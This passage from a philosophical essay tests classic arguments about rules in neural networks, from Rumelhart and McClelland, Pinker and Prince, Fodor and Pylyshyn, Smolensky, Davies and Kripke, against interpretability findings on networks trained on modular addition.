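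They also tested the network on 86 new verbs, 72 of them regular. The correct form was among its strong responses for 60 of the regular verbs, and was the only strong response for 48. It produced both "wept" and "weeped" for "weep". But it produced "membled" for "mail" and "squawked" for "squat", and had no strong response for "jump".

Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child need not work out the rules, "nor even that there are rules". They considered describing their network as one large rule or as a store of memorised pairs, and thought neither description quite right. The network stores associations, but it keeps them all in the same weights, where similar verbs reinforce one another.

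Pinker and Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that the network cannot represent certain words, does not master the past tense, and can learn rules that no human language has. For example, it could learn to reverse the order of a verb's sounds about as easily as to copy them, since every weight starts at zero and nothing favours copying. They concluded that the facts about language are good evidence for rules in the mind.

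Their criticism of this particular network is convincing. The regular rule applies to a verb whatever it sounds like, and people add the ending even to odd invented verbs such as "ploamph". The network's tendency to add the ending depended strongly on how closely a verb resembled those it was trained on. The "gived" stage also began just when the training verbs changed. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that their schedule exaggerated this change, but pointed out that children's vocabularies do grow suddenly.

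These failings do not carry over to the addition networks, because the input symbols in modular addition have nothing in common and the network has to create useful similarities by learning its embeddings. Rumelhart and McClelland write that their network could generalise only because the input patterns for different verbs overlapped, and the designers supplied that overlap by choosing the sound features.

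The two tasks also differ in how well a rule fits them. Seidenberg and Plaut describe the past tense as quasiregular, meaning that it has a main pattern and other forms deviate from it to different degrees. "Kept" ends like a regular verb but changes the vowel, while "went" has almost nothing in common with "go". A network that blends similar cases has an advantage with such verbs. The addition table has no exceptions, so blending alone would be a poor substitute for the rule.

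### Systematic thought

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). People who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A system that builds both thoughts from the same symbols, using rules that depend on how the symbols are arranged, will have both abilities. A network could have one without the other, depending on its weights. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks either leave this systematicity unexplained or implement a symbol system, in which case they are not an alternative to one.

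Results on modular arithmetic support the part of the argument about design, because they show that a network's design permits systematic behaviour but does not guarantee it. A network trained on modular addition can memorise its training pairs long before it generalises, and Power and colleagues' networks never generalised on x³ + xy² + y.

But it doesn't follow that a systematic network must implement a symbol system of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, where a complex symbol contains its parts. On the clock, the point for 8 + 6 is the point for 2, so nobody can recover the 8 and the 6 from it.

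Addition is an easy case, however, because 8 + 6 and 6 + 8 have the same answer. Combining permutations is a harder test because order usually matters, as it does in a sentence about who loves whom. The permutation networks had separate embeddings for the left and right positions, so they had to learn each permutation twice. Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint applies here, because the design would have allowed a network to learn a permutation in only one position.

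*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* argues that the success of language models challenges several long-held assumptions about neural networks. That success is good evidence that networks can behave systematically. It doesn't settle whether their design explains the behaviour, and on that question the 1988 argument is still somewhat persuasive.

### Are rules only approximate?

Paul Smolensky argued instead, in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), that symbolic rules describe a network only approximately, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics, and that an exact account has to refer to the activity of the units. Pinker and Prince rejected this comparison for systems that really use rules. They pointed out that nobody calls a program an approximate description of a computer, because the program and the circuits are both exact descriptions at different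 levels.

We can test this by checking whether the finer description predicts answers that break the rule. It does for the past-tense network, whose weights lead to "membled", but not for the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. That network's average loss on held-out pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. A wrong prediction gives the right answer a probability of at most one half, and so a loss of at least 0.69 for that pair. With about 8,900 held-out pairs, even one mistake would have raised the average to about 8 × 10⁻⁵, more than 300 times the measured value, so the rule gives every answer exactly.

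The network can have a real rule even though its answer is only the highest of 113 scores and a large enough disturbance could put another score on top. A computer also depends on margins, because its 0s and 1s are ranges of voltage and enough electrical noise can turn one into the other. We can't use the rule for addition to predict which sums will fail first if the network is damaged, but we can use the geometry, because some pairs get a weak signal at some frequencies. Similarly, we can't predict from a program which calculations will fail when a chip overheats. Smolensky's description suits the past-tense network, and Pinker and Prince's suits the addition network.

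Pinker and Prince also distinguish three ways in which a network could relate to a theory based on symbols:

- In implementational connectionism, the network's parts carry out the steps of the familiar rules.
- In eliminative connectionism, which they attribute to Rumelhart and McClelland, no parts of the network correspond to such steps, and the rules are at best a rough summary.
- In revisionist connectionism, the network has parts with meanings that predict its behaviour, but they look little like the symbols a theorist would have proposed without knowing about networks.

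The addition network fits the revisionist description best. Totals that differ by 113 are the same point on a circle, so none of the network's states stands for the total before subtraction. The network therefore does not implement the rule "add, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more". It also doesn't fit eliminative connectionism, because researchers can identify the role of each frequency and predict the effect of removing it.

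Llama-3.1-8B comes closer to implementing a familiar rule. It answers questions about months by adding ordinary numbers and then converting the sum to a month. But it seems to do the addition using circles, so a step in a familiar rule can itself be carried out geometrically.

### A single cause behind every sum

Davies's account of tacit knowledge gives more exact conditions for a structure to play the part of a rule. As Budding explains it, the main requirement is causal systematicity. If many inputs and outputs follow a common pattern, a common mechanism inside the system must be responsible for all of them.

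Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. If one structure in the network connects the Eiffel Tower to Paris, altering it should change how the network completes every sentence about where the tower is. If the network has memorised each sentence separately, altering one memory should change only one completion.

The same test applies to the circles. Of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, 225 include the number 8 (113 have it first and 113 have it second, but 8 + 8 is in both groups). According to the formula, moving 8 to the position of 9 on every circle would change all 225 answers and leave the other 12,544 the same. Nanda and colleagues' ablations are only indirect evidence that the sums share a mechanism in this way.

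Davies also requires that the inputs and outputs have meanings, which we can grant here if the symbols stand for numbers. A second requirement is that inputs that belong together share some property that causes the system to process them alike. Davies thought networks would fail this second requirement because the activity a word produces can vary with its context. "Coffee" may produce one pattern in "drinking coffee" and another in "a cup of coffee".

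Budding replies that similar inputs only need embeddings that lie close together. The addition network meets Davies's stricter requirement of a shared property, because the symbol 8 turns on the same input unit and has the same embedding in every sum. Closeness would be a poor guide anyway, since 8 and 9 can be neighbours on a circle but need different answers, while 8 + 6 and 5 + 9 need the same answer and have no number in common.

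Davies's account implies that the circles are tacit knowledge of addition modulo 113. If tacit knowledge of a rule counts as having the rule, the learned geometry is not an alternative to a rule.

To meet Davies's requirement, an intervention must change the answers that belong to the pattern and leave the others alone. Without this test, the requirement could seem too easy to meet, because all of a network's answers pass through the same weights, so perhaps any network would count as a single mechanism, including one that has memorised everything.

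Budding applies this standard to work by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited GPT-J's weights so that the model placed a landmark in a different city. The change usually carried over to paraphrases without affecting unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues (2023) later found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so a successful edit does not establish where the model stores a fact. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and it is weaker than the evidence for the addition circles, where researchers can trace the calculation from the embeddings to the logits.

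A network can also have tacit knowledge of a rule before its answers conform to it. Nanda and colleagues' network was already building its circles while it still did badly on held-out pairs. A complete table of sums conforms to the rule without tacit knowledge of it, because no common structure produces its answers.

### A new number or a new modulus

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe some networks as having "principled understanding", meaning that the model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. They expect such a model to no longer need its stored examples and to handle new cases better. The addition network does both, but its new cases are always new pairs of numbers it saw in training.

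If the number 112 had never appeared in a training question, nothing would have pushed its embedding towards the right place, and weight decay would have shrunk it towards zero. An embedding of zero puts a number at the centre of every circle, where its cosine and sine are both zero. The products in the trigonometric identities are then zero too, so the circles give every candidate answer the same score. The network could still have learned to output 112, because it is the answer to questions such as 50 + 62, but it would not have been able to add 112 to other numbers.

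A person with the written rule could use 112 as soon as they learned that it comes after 111. The network needs outside help, but if a researcher placed 112 at the right angle on each circle, the formula predicts that all 225 sums containing it would be correct. One solved example would be enough to find those angles, because 112 + 1 = 0 puts 112 one step before 0.

Changing the modulus takes more work. The hours are 30° apart on a 12-hour clock, but would be about 27.7° apart on a 13-hour clock. On the 13-hour clock, 8 + 6 should give 1, but the old circle still gives 2. The part of the network that multiplies sines and cosines could in principle stay the same, because the trigonometric identities it uses hold for all angles. The numbers' positions on the circle and the output weights would have to change.

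For addition modulo 113, the three ways of storing the answers compare as follows:

| Change | Complete table | Written rule | Circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include a number left out before | 225 new entries | none | one new embedding |
| Use 114 as the modulus | about half the entries, plus those for the extra number | replace 113 with 114 | move every number except 0 |
| Make one sum an exception | one entry | one extra clause | an extra mechanism for that pair |

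Handling a new number takes far less work with the circles than with the table. The circles are worse than the written rule at handling a new modulus, because the modulus is a separate term in the rule but is built into the positions of all the numbers in the geometry.

The network may still have a rule for its own modulus, since a program with 113 typed into it also has to be edited before it can use 114. But the network lacks the general idea of modular addition. Beckmann and Queloz introduce understanding as an ability that helps with new circumstances and counterfactual predictions. "What would 8 + 6 be if the day had 13 hours?" is a fair question by that standard, but the network can't take it as input.

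Another of their examples, the induction head, is more general in this respect. It is a circuit in language models that continues repeated patterns. If "Michael" was followed by "Jordan" earlier in a text, the circuit raises the logit for "Jordan" when "Michael" appears again. It works for random sequences of tokens too, so it has something like a blank that any token can fill, as long as the token is in the model's vocabulary. Beckmann and Queloz say that the circuit falls short of a principle that connects facts, so a mechanism can apply widely without capturing much about any subject.

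Another advantage of a written rule is that a system can consult it and someone can amend it. Researchers can change the circles in the addition network, but no part of the network can look up how it adds. The transformers that Russin and colleagues trained come closer to consulting a rule. They stored a familiar ordering along a line but worked out an unfamiliar one from a list in the input, so a single network can use a geometry for one problem and written statements for another.

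### What Kripke's puzzle adds

Another, older worry is whether any finite set of answers, or any mechanism, can determine which rule a system follows. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) traces it to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that one can make any course of action agree with some rule. Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle about addition in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and you work out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic claims that by "plus" you have always meant "quus". Quus gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise it gives 5. All your past additions fit both, so what makes 125 the right answer and not 5? *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) concludes that a model based only on finite past uses cannot capture what "plus", or any other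 expression, means.

Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 30% of the pairs in an addition table modulo 113, leaving out about 8,900. Each missing pair could have any of 113 answers, so the number of complete tables that fit the training data has more than 18,000 digits. Yet the networks that generalised learned addition. The examples and the training procedure together determined this result, since the examples alone fit all of those tables.

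The argument from finite use therefore proves less about what a network can learn than it seems to. But training can also lead a network to the wrong rule, as it would with Musat's two-weight model if the intended rule were to double the second number.

A natural reply to Kripke's sceptic is that what you mean depends on how you are disposed to answer. Kripke objects that people can deal with only finitely many sums, while addition covers infinitely many. This objection does not apply to addition modulo 113, which has only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so researchers can run the network on all of them and see whether it ever gives a quus-like answer.

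Kripke's other objection, that people are also disposed to make mistakes, still applies. Modulo 113, 68 + 57 is 12. If a network answered 5 for this pair and got all the others right, it might have made a mistake in addition, or it might have correctly computed a function with one exception, and its answers would be the same in both cases.

Looking inside the network would help decide whether to call the answer 5 a mistake. If the circles favour 12 but some leftover memorised activity makes the network output 5, "mistake" is a good description, and removing that activity should restore the right answer. But if a neuron responds only to this pair and raises the logit for 5, the exception is part of what the network computes.

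The sceptic can still ask why the network *ought* to answer 12. Beckmann and Queloz discuss Mollo and Millière's (2025) argument that training can supply a standard of correctness. Training selects internal states for their effects, much as evolution selects organs, so the states acquire functions that they can fail to perform. But if 68 + 57 was not among the training pairs, training never rewarded the answer 12 for it. The standard applies to this pair only if training selected the circles, which also produce answers for held-out pairs, so the geometry extends the standard to cases that the list of training examples does not cover.

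Even a system with explicit rules depends on a structure that carries them out without further instructions. The instruction "add the two numbers" produces nothing until something determines what counts as adding, and a second instruction explaining the first would need the same help. In a computer, the instructions end at an adding circuit, whose wires and switches produce the right sums without reading another instruction.
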